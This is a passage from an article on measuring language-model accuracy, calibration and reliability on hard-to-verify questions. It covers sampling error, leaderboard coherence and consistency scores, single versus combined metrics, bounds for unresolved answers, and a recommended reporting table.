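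The 35-point gap matters to someone who will rely on the explanation as well as the answer, such as a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. But it is not a fair measure of overconfidence, because the model gave only the probability that its answer was right. Right answers with unsound support account for 18.75 of the 35 points. To test confidence in the answer and its support together, a researcher should ask the model for the probability that the answer is right and its support is sound.

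A developer deciding whether to show users agreement instead of stated confidence needs to know the 3.5-point gap. The larger gap still applies to the percentages the model writes now, such as "90%" beside an answer.

The choices can also be combined. Agreement exceeds the corrected accuracy by 6.6 points and the share of right, supported answers by 22.25 points. A researcher who chose a measure after seeing the results could therefore report a gap anywhere from 3.5 to 35 points without stating a false number.

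### Sampling error

A different set of questions would have given different results even with the same measures. To estimate by how much, take each answer's confidence minus its outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In the running example, these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.45. The 95% margin for their average is

1.96 × 0.45 / √80 ≈ 0.10,

or 10 points either way. The gap of 16.25 points could therefore plausibly be anything from 6 to 26, so the model is almost certainly overconfident, but by an uncertain amount. If the 3.5-point gap has a similar margin, it could easily be zero. Distinguishing it from zero would take about 640 answers. With 8,000 answers, the margin would shrink to about 1 point, but the four gaps in the table would remain just as far apart.

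Whether to ask more questions or repeat each one more times depends on how consistent the model is. The job-search company Indeed simulated a model that was right 70% of the time. With one reply per question, the margin of error was about 9 percentage points for 100 questions, 6 for 200 and 4.5 for 400. With five replies to each of 100 questions, it was 4 points.

That last result is unusually favourable, because some questions in the simulation were barely harder than others. In general, k replies per question multiply the margin by

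√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of replies to the same question. In the simulation, ρ was about 0.025, and five replies cut the margin by more than half. If ρ were 0.8, as it might be for facts that a model either knows or doesn't, they would cut it by only 8%, while doubling the number of questions would cut it by 29%.

Treating five replies to one question as five independent questions makes the margin of error too small. The recommended method is to draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep all the replies to each, and recalculate the measure, repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. This also works for measures that have no simple formula for the margin of error, such as AUROC.

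### Joint reports in current use

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and the hallucination rate separately for AA-Omniscience, and gives them separate weights in its overall ranking. Neither figure measures the support for an answer. The company's Decision Index, for models that choose from fixed options, comes closer to a joint report. Most of that index uses the Decision Score, which rewards accuracy and calibrated confidence. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a coherence test with 120 questions. It reorders or relabels their options and sometimes negates the wording of yes-or-no questions.

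A question scores 0 on this test if the model's preferred option changes between versions. Otherwise the score depends on how much the probability p of that option varies. With K options, Artificial Analysis converts p to (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), so that a blind guess counts as 0. It then subtracts the range of the converted values from 1. If a question has four options and the model gives its preferred one a probability of 85% in one version and 70% in another, the converted values are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.8. A model that always prefers the same wrong option with the same probability scores 1, so the test can't replace a measure of accuracy.

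The Holistic Agent Leaderboard divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and uses twelve measures to assess them. Its overall score averages the first three. Consistency includes whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts, Rabanser and colleagues score the task (2p − 1)². Four successes in five attempts score 0.36. Because the formula separates consistency from ability, an agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five.

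Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. It is nearly the same for the running example and for a model that states 62.5% confidence in every answer, so readers need the separate figures for calibration and discrimination, which the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also publishes. The AUROC formula on the leaderboard's *Methodology* page gives tied confidences half credit, so the paper's formula may omit ties only for simplicity.

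Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score highly. The same reasoning applies to support when a single false explanation could do serious harm.

### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), from Google researchers, measures whether a model answers easy questions correctly every time. It uses 136 families of four similar prompts, such as requests to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The researchers sampled six replies to each prompt from each of 18 models. The main score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct replies in a row.

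| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra grows from 6.6 points on one attempt to 29.4 on sixteen, mostly because of how the sixteen-attempt score is calculated. If five of six replies to a prompt are right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error, so one bad reply in 24 reduces the family's score to a third. That score is still useful to someone who will run the same task many times unattended, but it exaggerates the difference for someone who asks a question once.

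On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from prompts it got right only sometimes. A single reliability figure combines these cases, although they need different remedies. Repeated sampling would reveal uncertainty on the prompts a model sometimes got right, but not on those it always got wrong.

The results are weak evidence about factual knowledge because about 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, and the researchers kept only prompts that had caused at least one failure in a panel of models. A perfect score is also not a human standard. People answered one prompt from each family once and were right 90.8% of the time. If their attempts were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time.

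The exam also shows why a report should relate confidence to outcome. Kelly and colleagues had a model examine failed answers, and it found hedging in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second model found less hedging but ranked the companies in the same order. Nobody counted hedges in right answers, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's models were better at recognising their mistakes or hedged more often overall.

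### One score or several

People who choose between models have to weigh accuracy against errors, and a single score makes that weighing explicit. It also stops a company from advertising whichever of five measures favours its model, and gives developers one target that is harder to game. A model can get a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question, but it can't reach a high net score that way. Jackson and colleagues chose a single index for AA-Omniscience to stop rewarding models for guessing.

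A single score makes the same judgment for every user about how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declines every question and a model that gets half right and half wrong both score 0. The model that declines is useless to a historian who can check every answer in an archive, but the one that answers could be dangerous to a patient who can't check what it says.

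A harsher penalty for wrong answers does not remove the problem. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. Under that rule, the running example would score −70 on its 100 questions, less than if it had declined them all, but its 50 right answers would still be valuable to the historian. The test also reports ordinary accuracy, so readers can see the penalty's effect.

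An average can also hide a weakness on one measure behind a gain on another. Suppose a report averages accuracy (62.5%), the share of answers with sound support (51.25%) and 1 minus the calibration error (83.75%). The running example would score 65.8%. If the model stated 62.5% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would fall to zero and the average would rise to 71.25%, even though its confidence would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

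Combining many tests into one score adds to the problem. When Artificial Analysis announced the current version of its overall ranking in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 came first but led only three of the nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 12 points lower overall but led a test of tasks carried out in a computer terminal. The overall score would have misled someone who needed a model for that kind of work.

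Defenders of a single score can fairly argue that readers given several figures will combine them anyway, often carelessly, so it is best to publish the counts alongside a headline score chosen in advance for a stated use. Anyone can then use the eight counts and the number of declined questions to calculate accuracy, the confidence gap, the Brier score, AUROC and the score under any penalty. If a model states many different percentages, a file with one line per answer serves the same purpose. When a low score on one measure is unacceptable regardless of the others, a required minimum works better than an average. Holistic Agent Leaderboard recommends such minimums for consistency and safety before an organisation deploys an agent.

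### A procedure for questions without a reliable key

Before collecting answers, researchers should write down what will count as right, which confidence signal they will use, and how they will treat hedges, refusals and missing percentages. They should also set the standard for sound support and the date when the answer key will close. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings and decisions about using agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. Making these choices early prevents researchers from picking the ones that give the most attractive result, though it doesn't make the choices correct.

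Experts should then check a random sample of answers as thoroughly as the questions require, without seeing the model's confidence or the grader's marks. Choosing the easiest answers to check would probably make the model look better than it is, because facts recorded in many places are easier to check and easier for a model to learn. A sample of 80 gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for accuracy, whether the full test has 800 answers or 8,000.

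Researchers can sample more heavily from some groups if they weight the results afterwards. Suppose that, as in the running example, 62.5% of the answers in the full test are at one confidence level and 37.5% are at the other. Experts check 50 answers at each level and find 38 (76%) right at the first and 20 (40%) right at the second. The plain average is 58%, but weighting each level by its share of the full test gives the correct figure of 62.5%.

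Thorough checking takes a lot of work even for easy questions. Half the people who tried the prompts behind *Humanity's First Exam* needed no more than about a minute and a half, yet an audit removed 115 of the 251 families that people had found easy enough. The reasons included ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. Removing doubtful questions is sensible when there are plenty of others, but in a test of hard-to-verify questions it would remove the questions the test is meant to cover.

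Researchers should run coherence tests on the answers that experts don't check, to find contradictions and not to mark answers right.

Some of the answers in the expert sample will remain unresolved. Researchers should report the lowest possible accuracy, which counts every unresolved answer as wrong, and the highest, which counts every one as right. If r of the n attempted answers are right and u are unresolved, these are r/n and (r + u)/n.

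Suppose experts can't settle 10 of the 80 answers in the running example. The model gave all 10 with 60% confidence, and the grader had passed 6 of them and failed 4. That leaves 44 answers known to be right and 26 known to be wrong, so accuracy is between 44/80 and 54/80, or 55% and 67.5%. The confidence gap is between 11.25 and 23.75 points, so the model is overconfident on this set however the 10 answers turn out. Accuracy at 90% confidence is still 76%, but at 60% it could be between 20% and 53%.

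Leaving out the ten answers would give 44/70, or 62.9%, which looks more precise only because we would be assuming that the model does equally well on questions experts can't settle. Adding a margin for sampling error at each end of the bounds gives a range of about 44% to 78% for similar questions.

Contradictions can narrow the range of possible accuracy. If four of the ten answers form two contradictory pairs, at least two of them are wrong, and the highest possible accuracy falls from 67.5% to 65%. Comparing two models on the same questions can also reduce the uncertainty, because answers they share can't affect the difference in their accuracy. If both gave the same answer to seven of the ten, only the other three could shift the difference, by at most 3.75 percentage points in either direction.

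*Humanity's First Exam* includes a similar calculation for replies without an answer. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals, replies cut off by a length limit and technical failures as wrong, then recalculated the scores counting them all as right. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 63.0% to 67.4%, and three pairs of neighbouring models changed places, so the treatment of missing answers had little effect on the ranking.

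Bounds suit questions that have an answer nobody has yet established. When experts disagree because a question has no single right answer, both the upper and lower bounds would be misleading, because each counts the reply as simply right or wrong. Those questions belong in a separate group, with the split of expert opinion shown beside the model's answer.

### The minimum a report should state

A report can fit the essentials into one table. The entries here are based on the running example, assuming the ten answers above remain unresolved.

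| What to state | Running example |
|---|---|
| Model and test | Model version and settings, how the researcher chose the 100 questions, and the date of the key |
| Attempts | 80 attempted and 20 declined, with the rule for hedged and partial answers |
| Accuracy as first graded | 50% of all questions and 62.5% of attempts, with a margin of 11 points for the second figure |
| Grader | Sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.85, which give a corrected accuracy of 59.4% |
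| Unresolved answers | 10, so accuracy on attempts is between 55% and 67.5% before sampling error |
| Support | 35 of 80 answers both right and soundly supported, with the standard the experts applied |
| Coherence | The tests used, the number of answers tested and the number of contradictions found |
| Confidence | Stated percentages averaging 78.75%, with the exact prompt and the rule for missing values |
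| Calibration and discrimination | A confidence gap of 16.25 points, with a margin of 10, and an AUROC of 0.68 |
| Underlying counts | The eight counts by outcome, support and confidence, with unresolved answers listed separately |
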